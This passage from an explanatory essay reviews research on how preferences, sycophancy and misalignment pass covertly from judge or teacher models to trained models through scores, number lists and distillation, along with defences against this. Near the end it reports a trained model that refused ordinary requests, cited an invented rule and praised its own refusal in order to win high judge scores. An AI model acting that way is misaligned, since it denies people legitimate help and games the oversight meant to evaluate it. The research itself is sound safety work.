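Transfer appeared in some cells but not in others. To explain the difference, Kim and Choi worked out what a single training step does to S. Let d(c) be half the difference between the advantages that the two judges would give to list c. Let k(c) be how much making that list more likely also raises the policy's preference for sloths over lemurs. Then, to a first approximation,

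ΔS ≈ η · Σ d(c) · k(c) = η · N · corr(d, k) · σ_d · σ_k

Here η is the learning rate, N is the number of lists in the step (256), corr(d, k) is the correlation between d and k, and σ_d and σ_k are their standard deviations. S grows if the lists that move this policy toward sloths are also the ones that the sloth judge favours more than the lemur judge does.

Suppose the sloth judge gives slightly higher scores to lists with many o's. Learning to write more o's may not make the policy favor sloths more, and could instead push it toward lemurs. A trait can therefore show up clearly in a judge's scores and still have no effect on the policy, or the opposite of the expected effect.

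The two judges' scores hardly differ, and the trait accounted for only 0.4–4% of the judges' total effect on the scores in these experiments. But most of what the judges have in common cancels out in d, so it doesn't hide the difference between them.

Kim and Choi divide the route from judge to answer into four stages.

**Emission** measures how strongly the trait shows up in the judge's scores. The researchers made eight versions of each judge by changing the wording of its instructions or the random seed of its fine-tuning. They then divided how much scores differed between judges with different animals by how much they differed between versions of the same judge. Emission is the logarithm of that ratio. It was clearly positive in 45 of the 46 cells. For invented words, changing the animal made about 40% more difference on average than changing the version, and for numbers it made about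 10% more.

The trait showed up in superficial features of the lists. Judges favoured invented words that shared letters with their animal's name. In lists of numbers, the animal named in the instructions shifted the judge toward larger or smaller values, and these shifts were unrelated to the animals' real sizes.

**Absorption** is corr(d, k), the match between the judge's preferences and the policy's response. Researchers can measure it before training. In 35 cells where all eight versions of each judge had scored the same lists, absorption averaged over the versions correlated at 0.49 with the transfer that followed.

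**Transfer** is the value of S after 80 steps. Absorption can change during training because the policy starts to write different lists and respond to them differently. In one cell, absorption was near zero at the start and became positive during training with one of the judges, and in another it reversed.

**Behaviour** is the effect on the policy's answers. A policy can give the word "sloth" a higher probability inside a fixed sentence without choosing sloths more often when asked. In one of the cells with the largest transfer, the capitalized word "Sloth", which would begin a direct answer, did not become more likely.

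These stages explain results better than they predict them. The cell with the highest absorption showed no detectable transfer. A rule based on absorption correctly classified 57% of cells as showing transfer or not, while always guessing "no transfer" would have been right for 61%.

### How much was transferred

Kim and Choi found transfer in 17 cells at a 5% false-discovery rate, meaning about one in 20 positive findings should be false. One more cell narrowly missed this threshold. In all 18, the policy moved toward its judge's animal, and six of them used lists of numbers. Ten cells passed a stricter test that allows for dependence between cells. Among the remaining 28, a few estimates pointed away from the judge's animal, but none strongly enough to count as a reversal.

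The researchers had run extra seeds for 35 of the cells, and they tested these runs separately as a partial replication. Eleven of the 35 cells met the standard on the extra runs alone, again all in the judge's direction.

In one cell, the invented words were less meaningless than intended. Early in training, the Qwen policy often wrote words such as "squishy" and "gooey", and the judge that preferred slugs rewarded them. Excluding that cell did not change the other 17 results.

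The effects were small. S averaged 0.035 across the 18 cells, so the odds of one animal's name over the other differed between the paired policies by a factor of about 1.07. If one policy gave the two names equal probability, the other would favour its judge's animal by about 52 to 48.

Even less of this appeared in the answers the policies wrote. The researchers sampled answers in twelve cells and found a shift toward the judge's animal in two, by 0.5 and 0.9 percentage points (measured, like S, as half the gap between paired policies). Neither shift is statistically significant after correcting for twelve tests, and one of the two cells was not among the 18 with established transfer. In a third cell, the answers moved 0.6 points away from the judge's animal.

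Longer training did not always strengthen the effect. When Kim and Choi extended one cell to 160 steps, giving the policy twice the usual number of scores, S peaked at about 0.10 near step 48 and fell to 0.02 by the end.

The results also varied greatly from run to run. Random seeds accounted for 96–98% of the variation in S for a given pair of animals, so a single pair of runs gives almost no information about those animals. This is reason for caution about the large differences between cats, lions and pandas in the earlier experiment. The error margins that Magistrali and colleagues report reflect differences among their 50 test questions, not among repeated training runs.

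### Judges that like rude or harsh answers

A taste for sloths is harmless, so Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with dispositions that a developer would not want. They told the judge that it loved being rude, harsh or persuasive, and told the paired judge that it loved being polite, gentle or neutral. The policy still wrote only numbers or invented words. They ran 40 pairs of runs in each of twelve cells and tested the policy by asking it to describe its own manner.

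At the end of training, the policy's self-description had moved toward the judge's disposition in four cells and away from it in two. The clearest case was a Qwen policy that wrote invented words for a judge that favored harshness. Its shift toward harshness was about as large as the typical variation between seeds.

The researchers also used the policy's probabilities to work out which of two answers it would choose. These implied choices moved toward the judge's disposition in three cells, all with Qwen, by at most one percentage point. In two other cells they moved away from it by up to about 0.8 points. With a judge that liked rudeness and lists of numbers, the policy's self-description became more polite, but its implied choices became ruder.

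Absorption was more useful here than with animals. The three cells with the lowest absorption showed no transfer at any point, and the other nine all first moved in the direction it predicted. Kim and Choi suggest that developers could use such measurements to screen a judge for particular dispositions before training. However, absorption predicted only how a run would begin, as the two cells that ended up moving away from the judge had positive absorption at the start.

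### What in the scores carried the trait

To find out which part of the scores mattered, Kim and Choi first replaced the eight scores in each group with fixed ranks in two of the cells with sloths and lemurs. Fixed ranks preserve the order of the lists but not the distances between their scores. Transfer hardly changed, going from 0.073 to 0.060 in one cell and from 0.089 to 0.095 in the other.

Each ranking of eight carries at most 15.3 bits, so the 2,560 groups in a run could carry at most about 39,000 bits, or less than 5 kilobytes. Identifying one of the twelve animals Kim and Choi used takes only 3.6 bits, so the rankings' low capacity could not have kept the judge's favourite animal out of the policy.

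In a second test, the researchers gave both paired policies the average of the two judges' scores. Transfer disappeared, although the policies moved about as far from their starting point as before and followed the format equally well. This was in one sense inevitable, because only chance can separate two paired policies that receive identical rewards, but it confirms that the transfer came from the difference between the judges rather than a flaw in the pairing.

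It is less clear what the difference consisted of. When the researchers changed the judge's instructions from "You love" to "You hate", its scores shifted in much the same way as before. Of the six cells they retrained, five showed transfer with the loving judge and three with the hating judge. In those three, a judge told that it hated otters, for example, gave the policy a stronger preference for otters than a judge told that it hated beavers did.

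They also tried instructions that named both animals and changed only which one the judge liked. Emission then fell to a fifth or less of its previous level. Much of the trait in the scores therefore came from the animal's name appearing in the instructions, not from the judge's attitude toward it. A judge without such instructions might have a real preference for an animal but convey nothing about it through lists of numbers.

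In another test that supports this conclusion, Kim and Choi fine-tuned judges on comparisons that mentioned both animals in the same words and differed only in which one was preferred. These judges consistently chose the preferred animal in new comparisons, but policies trained on their scores did not acquire the preference. Without similar controls for rudeness and harshness, we can't tell whether the policies in those experiments responded to the judge's disposition or to a word in its instructions.

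### Judges built on other models

All the transfer described so far was between copies of the same model. Kim and Choi also had the Qwen judge score the Llama policy and the Llama judge score the Qwen policy. They then tried larger, 8-billion-parameter judges from both families.

The trait was as visible in these judges' scores as before, with positive emission in 45 of 46 cells when the judge came from the other family. But it raised the scores of different lists. The score differences between a pair of new judges correlated at most 0.12 with the differences between the policy's own judges on the same lists.

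When the judge came from the other family, no cell met the standard for transfer. S averaged 0.002, compared with 0.016 in the same cells when the policy's own model was the judge. The 95% interval was −0.001 to 0.005, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect about a third as large as the original. The 8-billion-parameter judges scored lists in eight cells where transfer had been established, and none of the 16 combinations met the standard. Even a larger judge from the policy's own family had no detectable effect, with S averaging −0.007, compared with 0.041 before.

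These policies learned from their judges' scores, moving roughly as far from their starting point as the others had. The scores contained information about the judge's animal, but training on them had no detectable effect on which animals the policies preferred. Whether a trait was passed on depended much less on the number of bits available than on whether the judge and the policy associated it with the same lists.

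Anthropic reported a similar pattern in the original work on imitation, where models did not reliably pick up a preference from number sequences written by a different base model. Magistrali and colleagues used the same model as policy and judge throughout and list tests across models as future work.

### When the text has a meaning

A shared model seems to matter less when the text is ordinary language. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) used a model's scores to select training examples from an existing dataset of preferred and rejected answers. They favoured examples where an instruction such as "respond in Spanish" increased the scoring model's preference for the answer already marked as better. The scoring model wrote nothing and changed no labels. Although the selected examples contained no Spanish, policies trained on them began to answer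 in Spanish, including policies from other model families.

In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) obtained similar results with more worrying traits. OLMo-2-1B scored 740,000 preference pairs under instructions to be sycophantic or malicious, and the researchers kept the 25,000 that fitted best. They then used DPO to train five policies on these pairs, starting from the scoring model itself and four other models with up to 8 billion parameters. All five became more sycophantic or more misaligned than policies trained on a random selection. The researchers measured sycophancy by how much a policy's answers to factual questions changed when the user expressed a belief about the answer.

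Selecting 25,000 pairs out of 740,000 can convey up to about 158,000 bits, or roughly 6 bits for each pair kept.

Aden-Ali and colleagues explain the effect with an approximation that they call log-linearity:

log P(r | s, p) ≈ ⟨ψ(p, r), φ(s)⟩

Here s is the instruction, p is the prompt and r is the answer. φ(s) and ψ(p, r) are lists of perhaps 10,000 numbers each, and the brackets mean multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. An instruction corresponds to a direction, and each example points slightly toward or away from it. A single example that points toward sycophancy may look like an ordinary answer about cooking. But over 25,000 examples, the consistent part grows 25,000-fold, while unrelated differences, if random, grow only about 158-fold, the square root of 25,000.

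In lecture notes on this work, Syla and Li (2026) add that the effect should carry over to other models if ψ is approximately the same for all of them, which they treat as a working assumption. This assumption is more plausible for ordinary text than for lists of numbers, because models trained on similar material probably associate the same answers with sycophancy, while lists of numbers have little meaning that models could have learned in common.

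Kim and Choi's results offer some support for this explanation. With invented words, judges from both families favoured the letters of their animal's name, a cue that both models recognized. In that setting, the Qwen policy's absorption under the other family's judge correlated with transfer at 0.84 across ten cells, although the effect was too small to establish in any single cell. With numbers, the models had no common cue, and absorption predicted little.

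However, Hu and colleagues kept only the most extreme 3% of a large existing dataset, whereas a judge in reinforcement learning has to score whatever the policy writes. So their result shows that one model's scores can pass a trait to an unrelated model, but not that this would happen in ordinary GRPO.

A taste for flattery like the café judge's can probably pass to the trained model even if the two models come from different families. Models from any family can recognize flattery in the text.

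### From likelihoods to written verdicts

In all the successful experiments, the score was a likelihood computed from the model's internal probabilities. A typical judge in post-training writes out a grade instead, and a preference for sloths that slightly changes the likelihood of a number list may not change the grade. If all eight lists in a group get the same grade, the policy learns nothing from them. The test with ranks doesn't show whether written grades would also pass on the trait, because the ranks came from exact likelihoods and ordered lists that would get the same written grade.

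A slight preference could still show up in how often the judge chooses one list over another. Suppose the judge picks a particular kind of list 51% of the time instead of 50% because of its favourite animal. By the same calculation as for the café judge, each choice supplies about 0.0003 bits of evidence, so 20,000 choices would supply about 6 bits, which may be too little for gradient descent to pick up.

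Magistrali and colleagues ran a preliminary test with a more typical judge. The policy wrote two number sequences, and the judge had to give the letter of the one that better reflected its "inner preferences". The researchers averaged the judge's probabilities over both orders of presentation and took the more probable sequence as its choice, so each label carried at most one bit.

When the judge's bias came only from its instructions, the results were the opposite of what transfer should have produced, which was a policy with normal labels that favoured the judge's animal more than the policy with swapped labels on most questions. The policy with normal labels did so on none of the questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. Both cat policies favoured cats more than the control did on at least 82% of the questions, so something other than the direction of the labels seems to have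 raised their preference.

The researchers then gave the biased instructions to a judge that had also acquired its bias through fine-tuning. The figures rose to 84% for lions and 62% for pandas, but reached only 2% for cats. The researchers suggest that a model's internal probabilities may convey its biases more directly than its stated choices do, or that the judge's prompt may need improvement.

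No one seems to have published an independent replication of either study yet, and neither study tested a policy with more than 7 billion parameters. They also didn't test a large judge that reads number lists or ordinary answers, writes out its grades and trains a policy from a different family. Many developers use a setup like this, and these experiments provide little evidence that a hidden trait would pass from judge to policy in it.

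## What imitating the judge's text or token probabilities transmits

A judge can write answers for the policy to imitate, or supply its own probability for each token, instead of scoring the policy's answers. Researchers call this distillation, with the judge as the teacher and the policy as the student. Traits have passed much more readily this way than through one score per answer, but only part of the reason is that text carries more bits.

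### How much of a demonstration concerns values

The information in each token of a demonstration is its surprise, −log₂ π(token | text so far) bits, where π is the policy's probability for that token. Suppose the judge opens its café answer with "What a great idea". If the policy gave "What" a probability of 1/16, that word carries 4 bits. If it then gave "a" a probability of 1/2, "a" carries 1 bit. Surprising tokens also change the weights more, because training raises the chosen token's score in proportion to 1 − π. At the earlier figure of about 1 bit per token, a 1,000-token demonstration carries about 1,000 bits, compared with at most 1 bit for a pass-or-fail verdict.

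But most of those bits have nothing to do with the judge's values. Some come from chance, such as whether the judge wrote "mistake" or "error", and others from the rent correction, which any competent judge would include. The part that reflects a trait depends on how far the judge's distribution over texts, P, lies from the distribution Q of a judge that lacks the trait but is otherwise the same. The average evidence for the trait in one demonstration is the KL divergence between the two, which is a sum over tokens:

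KL(P ‖ Q) = average over texts from P of Σᵢ [log₂ P(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) − log₂ Q(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁)]

If both judges choose between "mistake" and "error" at the same rates, the choice adds nothing to the sum, even if it is hard to predict.

Suppose the difference averages 0.01 bits per token. A 1,000-token demonstration would then supply 10 bits, or 1% of its total. Two demonstrations would supply the 20 bits needed to single out flattery from a million equally likely preferences. The café judge's choice between two tied answers supplied about 0.0072 bits, so one demonstration would supply as much information as nearly 1,400 such choices. If the judge picked the flattering answer 80% of the time, a demonstration would supply as much as about 36 choices.

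The 0.01 figure is only an illustration, and a longer answer doesn't always contain more evidence. If the flattering judge opens with praise in 90% of its answers and the other judge does so in 10%, the opening provides about 2.5 bits of evidence on average. If the judges write alike after that, a 1,000-token answer provides no more evidence than a 100-token one.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, measure this difference for single responses. Their preference gap is the response's log-probability when the teacher's prompt contains the trait, minus its average log-probability under several neutral prompts. They prove that the expected gap of the teacher's own responses equals the KL divergence from the neutral behaviour, averaged over the neutral prompts, so it cannot be negative even though the gap for a single response can be.

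The teachers in these experiments wrote sequences of numbers after reading a prompt that made them love owls or behave maliciously. In sequences about 40 tokens long, the five tokens with the largest gaps accounted for 67% of the total size of the gaps for owls and 71% for malice. Most tokens therefore provided little evidence about the trait.

Liu and colleagues then sorted a malicious teacher's sequences by gap per token, divided them into six groups of 10,000, and trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B on each group. From the highest-gap group to the lowest, the share of malicious answers was 36%, 41%, 33%, 13%, 16% and 0%. They also sorted sequences from a cat-loving teacher by how much an owl-loving prompt would have raised their probability. Students trained on the top two groups named owls about 16% of the time, while those trained on the other four did so less than 1% of the time. All six groups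 were the same size, so the amount of data cannot explain the difference. However, each group had only one training run, and the pattern was much weaker in Llama-3.1-8B.

Demonstrations also avoid the coverage problem, because a judge that writes its own answers can open every one with a compliment. If the policy opens only one answer in a million that way, each of the judge's compliments has a surprisal of about 20 bits under the policy.

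### Three ways to learn from a teacher

Distillation methods differ in where the training text comes from and how much of the teacher's probability distribution is used to train the student. In the formulas below, π is the student, π_T is the teacher, and each probability depends on the text so far.

In **supervised fine-tuning**, the student sees only text that the teacher wrote:

L = −Σᵢ log π(xᵢ), with x written by the teacher

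In **off-policy distillation**, the teacher also writes the text, but the student sees the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position:

L = Σᵢ KL(π_T ‖ π at position i), with x written by the teacher

In **on-policy distillation**, the student writes the text and sees the teacher's probability for each token it wrote:

L = Σᵢ [log π(xᵢ) − log π_T(xᵢ)], with x written by the student

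Suppose a café answer can open with one of three words:

| Opening word | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | log₂(teacher / student) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great | 30% | 5% | +2.6 |
| The | 60% | 80% | −0.4 |
| Your | 10% | 15% | −0.6 |

In supervised fine-tuning, the student trains on one sampled word, which is "Great" 30% of the time. In off-policy distillation, it trains on all three of the teacher's probabilities. For a given piece of text, averaging the fine-tuning gradient over the teacher's possible choices gives exactly the off-policy gradient, so both methods change the weights in the same direction on average. Using the full distribution removes the noise from sampling one word at a time.

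In on-policy distillation, the student writes a word and receives the number in the last column. This is the policy gradient again, except that each token has its own advantage:

Aᵢ = log π_T(xᵢ) − log π(xᵢ)

The method is therefore a form of reinforcement learning with one reward per token. The exact gradient also credits each token with the rewards of later tokens, but common implementations use a simpler token-level estimate. Kim and Choi's judges gave each list a single score, the sum of log π_T(xᵢ) over its tokens. On-policy distillation lets the student use each term of that sum separately.

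Coverage still matters because the student opens with "Great" only 5% of the time, so it seldom receives the reward of +2.6. The negative reward for "The" helps a little by moving some probability to other words. But a word that the student almost never writes gains almost nothing this way, so on-policy distillation is poorly suited to teaching entirely new behaviour.

The denser feedback can make training much faster. Thinking Machines estimated that it was 50–100 times more efficient than ordinary reinforcement learning. McKay, in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models*, reports that a model reached 70% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition with 1,800 hours of GPU time instead of 17,920. These comparisons start with a capable teacher and exclude the compute used to train it. A later paper, *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, found the token-level estimate brittle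 on long tasks.

Token rewards can pass on habits as well as skills. LMSYS (2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B by on-policy distillation with no reward for correct answers. The student learned to reason more briefly, like its teacher, while its performance stayed at its original level.

### Subliminal learning from text

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that a model can pick up a trait from text unrelated to it. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. After filtering out any references to the trait, they fine-tuned a student, which started as the same model without the instruction, on the sequences. The student then named owls as its favourite animal more often than it had before fine-tuning. They got similar results with code and written reasoning, and students trained on the output of misaligned teachers also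 became misaligned.

The effect can be easy to see. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a student that, when asked about its favourite animal, answered "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" The paper also notes that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and showed it in Qwen2.5-7B.

Liu and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment with up to 10,000 number sequences, ten passes through the data and three random seeds. On average, Qwen2.5-7B went from naming owls 1.1% of the time to 30.7%, and whales from 0.6% to 48.1%. The standard deviations across seeds were large, at 16 and 30 percentage points. The model's rate of malicious answers rose from zero to 29.5%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rate for owls rose from 1.0% to 17.8%, but the rates for four other animals and for malicious answers stayed below 1%.

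Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why this can happen. As Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, one sufficiently small step of gradient descent on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights toward the teacher's, provided that both started from the same weights. A simplified version of the argument takes only a few steps. Suppose training changed the teacher's weights by δ. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jδ, where J describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

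δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

The overlap cannot be negative, whatever the input was about. If the student had started from different weights, its J would differ and the overlap could be positive or negative.

The theorem doesn't show how far the student moves or whether its behaviour changes. It also assumes that the teacher acquired its trait through training. A teacher that only has "You love owls" in its prompt has the same weights as the student, so the theorem doesn't directly explain the experiments with prompted teachers.

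### What the student learns from the numbers

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that such a prompt acts like a steering vector, a direction added to the model's internal activations. They measured the average shift that a trait prompt caused in the teacher's activations and the average shift that fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers caused in the student's. The two shifts pointed in similar directions.

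They then intervened on these directions. Adding the student's shift to the original model made it express the trait much more often. Replacing the student's activations along that direction with the original model's removed more than half of the trait-related behaviour. Removing the teacher's shift while the teacher wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all the transfer, even though the teacher's prompt still contained the trait.

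This account also helps predict which traits will pass. Across 16 animals, the effect of steering the original Qwen model toward an animal correlated at 0.75 with the preference students acquired for that animal. Steering had no effect for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and none of these preferences transferred. Students could also learn random steering vectors from a teacher's output, but these gave them no recognizable trait. Number sequences can therefore transmit many kinds of shift in a teacher's activations, but only some affect what the student says about animals.

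Liu and colleagues tracked how such a shift builds up during training. At the start, a single example's preference gap correlated only weakly (0.05–0.27) with how far one update moved the student in the trait's direction. When they grouped examples by gap and trained on each group for 200 steps, the correlation rose to 0.77–0.85. The consistent part of many small updates accumulates, as it did with the 25,000 preference pairs.

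They also tested whether penalizing the student for moving too far along the trait's direction prevents transfer. The penalty reduced Qwen's rate of malicious answers from 29.5% to 6.4% with no loss of accuracy on the number task. An ordinary KL penalty strong enough to achieve the same reduction lowered accuracy by about 12 points. However, developers can use the directional penalty only for traits they already suspect.

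Egan and colleagues tried to find a trait without knowing what it was. They trained copies of a model on several datasets from the same teacher and looked for a change in the weights that varied little between datasets. A trait that affects everything the teacher writes should change the weights in much the same way each time, while the changes from learning each dataset's skills should vary more. They recovered animal preferences this way and suppressed them with little effect on performance. The method would miss a trait that only some datasets conveyed.

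These explanations are largely compatible, because Blank and colleagues describe what the student learns and Liu and colleagues describe how it accumulates. The main disagreements are about the training conditions. Blank and colleagues found that subliminal learning needed LoRA and an adaptive optimizer such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. With plain gradient descent, a few very large gradients drowned out the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* also attributes the effect to LoRA.

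But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, obtained transfer without either condition. They updated all the weights of Pythia-160M, a small text-completion model with no chatbot training, using plain gradient descent with a much higher learning rate. Larger chat models may behave differently.

Researchers also disagree about which feature of the numbers transmits the trait. When Cloud and colleagues shuffled the teacher's numbers across its responses, transfer fell sharply, suggesting that their order mattered. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's responses, then built new sequences by drawing every number independently at those rates. Students trained on these sequences still acquired 40–92% as much of the preference for dogs in Pythia models, but only 5–36% as much in OLMo models. In some models, the teacher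 can transmit this preference through little more than how often it writes each number.

A transferred trait may also depend on context. Egan and colleagues cite two groups that found the trait disappeared when the system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) differed between training and testing.

### The three methods compared

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) compared supervised fine-tuning, off-policy distillation and on-policy distillation with the same misaligned teachers. Each teacher was an ordinary chat model fine-tuned on 4,100 harmful answers of one kind, such as bad medical advice. The student was the same chat model without this fine-tuning.

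The students trained for three passes on 240 harmless prompts covering 29 topics, with up to five answers per prompt. For supervised fine-tuning and off-policy distillation, the teacher wrote the answers, and a separate model removed any that looked misaligned or incoherent. For on-policy distillation, the student wrote its own answers. The researchers then tested how often the students gave harmful but coherent answers to new questions.

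The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over four teachers. The teachers gave misaligned answers 83.3% of the time, and the student did so 6.7% of the time before training.

| Training method | Harmless general prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Off-policy distillation | 71.5% | 31.8% |

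On the general prompts, the students closed 66%, 79% and 85% of the gap between the original model and the teacher. A broader comparison used all twelve teachers and twelve kinds of test question:

| Model | Teacher | Supervised fine-tuning | On-policy distillation | Off-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.1% | 29.8% | 41.2% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.8% | 27.1% | 38.9% | 39.7% |
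| OLMo-3-7B | 46.5% | 26.3% | 36.5% | 36.0% |

On-policy and off-policy distillation scored about the same, and which one did better varied by model. Supervised fine-tuning scored 10 to 13 points lower than both.

Capacity alone doesn't predict this order. Off-policy distillation provides a probability for every token in a vocabulary of more than 100,000, while on-policy distillation provides one number per token, yet they transmitted about the same amount of misalignment. On-policy distillation also transmitted more than supervised fine-tuning, although the student never saw any text the teacher wrote. A token's reward may have a higher capacity than a token of text if all its decimal places count, but that capacity depends mostly on how precisely the computer stores the number, which has little to do with the teacher's values.

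A better explanation is that the rewards in on-policy distillation cancel most of what the teacher and student have in common. At the start of training, the student is identical to the original model from which the misaligned teacher was made. The reward for a token is therefore its log-probability under the teacher minus its log-probability under the original model. Magistrali and colleagues' judge used a similar subtraction to isolate its preference for cats. Where the two models give a token the same probability, the reward is zero and the weights don't change. In supervised fine-tuning, a surprising token changes the weights even if both models were equally likely to write it, and these irrelevant changes cancel only on average.

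Filtering probably widened the gap. Removing the teacher's harmful answers takes the most revealing text out of supervised fine-tuning, but off-policy distillation still trains the student on the teacher's full distribution at every position of the remaining answers, including its probabilities for harmful continuations. Askin and colleagues add that on-policy distillation applies the teacher's guidance to text the student is likely to write, even as the student changes.

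The mathematics results are further evidence against using the number of tokens to predict how much misalignment is transmitted. That training set had 7,500 problems and 6.25 times as many answers, which were also longer, and the students trained for about twice as many steps. Even so, all three methods transmitted much less misalignment. A misaligned teacher probably has few chances to word an algebra solution differently from an aligned teacher, so the KL divergence per token is small.

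In on-policy distillation, the teacher's token probabilities can pass on misalignment through harmless answers alone. To test whether the method worked by strengthening the occasional harmful answers that students wrote by chance, the researchers removed misaligned and incoherent answers before each update, which left 80–85% of the samples. After three passes, the Llama students gave misaligned answers 39.6% of the time with the filter and 39.3% without it, and the results for Qwen and OLMo were similarly close.

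Askin and colleagues also separated the teacher's effect from the text's by giving students one model's answers and another model's probabilities. In one test, they retrained misaligned students on the harmful answers that had made them misaligned, but used an aligned teacher's probabilities as the target. The Llama students' rate of misaligned answers fell from 75.3% to 3.3%, and the Qwen students' fell from 70.1% to 0.4%. In another test, a misaligned teacher supplied probabilities for the reference solutions to 2,000 mathematics problems. The students' misalignment rose to 21.8%, compared with 28.0% when the teacher had written the solutions itself.

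In off-policy distillation, the token probabilities determine which values the student learns, while the text affects how much it learns. A developer who checks only the text could approve a dataset of correct mathematics solutions and still train a misaligned student.

These teachers were much more extreme than a judge that mildly prefers flattery, and teacher and student always started from the same model. The experiments show how the methods compare under those conditions, but not how much of a mild preference would reach the student.

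### How many samples a preference needs

Tang and colleagues measured how transfer grows with the amount of training. They fine-tuned small teachers on synthetic documents that mentioned, for example, that bears were the most popular animal. The students then continued ordinary passages, and the researchers removed passages and continuations that mentioned the animal. Unlike Askin and colleagues, they used the teacher's full distribution at each position of the student's text, so their on-policy distillation conveys more information per token.

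After 5,024 samples, every student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than a student with a neutral teacher did. The median increase was 9 to 31 percentage points, depending on the animal. With 20,000 to 60,000 samples, the medians peaked at 16 to 43 points, so the first few thousand produced much of the effect.

The students did not need much variety in the text either. In a related test on stored passages, the researchers fixed training at 625 steps of 32 passages each and varied the number of distinct passages. A few hundred passages, each used many times, produced about 90% as much transfer as 20,000 different ones.

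Supervised fine-tuning on number sequences was slower. In Pythia-160M, one pass through 10,000 sequences raised the preference for dogs by an average of 7 points, and ten passes raised it by 28. These experiments used different teachers, and some teachers wrote little more than one number per sequence, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the full distribution.

The full distribution helps partly because it includes the teacher's probability for the word "bear" even when the passage is about something else. In another version of the training, the student learned only from the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position. Words related to the teacher's animal appeared among those ten more than a hundred times as often as among the original model's top ten. When the researchers excluded animal names from the training target, transfer between copies of the same model fell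 sharply but did not disappear.

Animal names may also explain how a preference can pass between different models. With number sequences, Liu and colleagues found almost no transfer between Qwen, Llama and Gemma. Students named owls 7–29% of the time when the teacher was the same model and 1–2% when it was a different one, even though each student trained on the sequences with the highest gaps by its own measure. Tang and colleagues detected transfer from number sequences between Pythia models with different starting weights and training order, but it was usually very small.

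When one model was trained to imitate another's full token distribution, a preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, including between Pythia and OLMo and between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. The word "bear", unlike a number, has the same meaning in both models of a pair. In a test with two sizes of Pythia, excluding animal names removed almost all of the transfer from the smaller model to the larger.

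How strongly a teacher expresses a preference only partly predicts how much of it students will acquire. Tang and colleagues rewrote the teachers' documents so that the remarks about bears came at the beginning or the end. Both sets of teachers showed about the same preference for bears, but students acquired far less of it from teachers whose documents began with the remarks. Teachers trained on first-person remarks showed a stronger preference than those trained on third-person remarks, yet passed on less of it. The researchers tested only one animal and one small model, and they don't know why the wording had this effect.

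## What critiques and written rationales add

A judge can also write a rationale of several hundred tokens before it scores the café answer, or write a critique for the policy noting that the rent correction is right but the tone is cold. Either text could reflect the judge's preference for praise, but its effect on the policy depends on where it goes. A rationale that the policy never sees can change the verdict, but the policy still learns only from the verdict. A critique that enters the policy's context or training target can transmit much more information about the judge.

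### The bound for seen and unseen text

If the judge writes a rationale before its verdict and the training program discards the rationale, the earlier limit on verdicts still applies. A 1,000-token rationale may contain about 1,000 bits, but a pass-or-fail verdict based on it carries at most one.

The rationale can still change what that one bit conveys. While reasoning, the judge may notice a wrong total it would otherwise have missed, and decide the comparison on that error instead of its taste. Reasoning could also strengthen the taste. If it leads the judge to pick the flattering answer in 80% of ties instead of 55%, each tie supplies nearly 40 times as much evidence for the preference.

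When training uses the critique c as well as the verdict, the bound gains a second term:

I(J; θ_N) ≤ Σ [H(vₜ | xₜ, yₜ, history) + H(cₜ | vₜ, xₜ, yₜ, history)]

If each token carries roughly 1 bit, a 100-token critique of every answer would raise the limit for the mathematics run from 320,000 bits to about 32 million. As with demonstrations, only some of those bits would depend on the judge's values.

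### Judges that reason before they score

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested how much difference a judge's reasoning makes when the policy it trains receives only the scores. They took the scores of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard and trained smaller Qwen3 models as judges to reproduce them on a scale from 0 to 9. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first, which they had learned by imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. Each judge then trained policies with GRPO.

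Policies trained by the immediate judges eventually got top scores from their own judge but falling scores from gpt-oss-120b. Policies trained by the reasoning judges got high scores from both. One of the most successful, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, got its high scores by refusing ordinary requests, citing an invented rule against them and praising its own refusal. Gpt-oss-120b kept rewarding this even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to prevent it. The policy also won about 90% of its comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark graded by GPT-4.1.

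A stable tendency to reward such refusals counts as a value under the definition used here, and no developer would want it. The policy learned to exploit this tendency without receiving a score from gpt-oss-120b, because the smaller judge had learned the same tendency.

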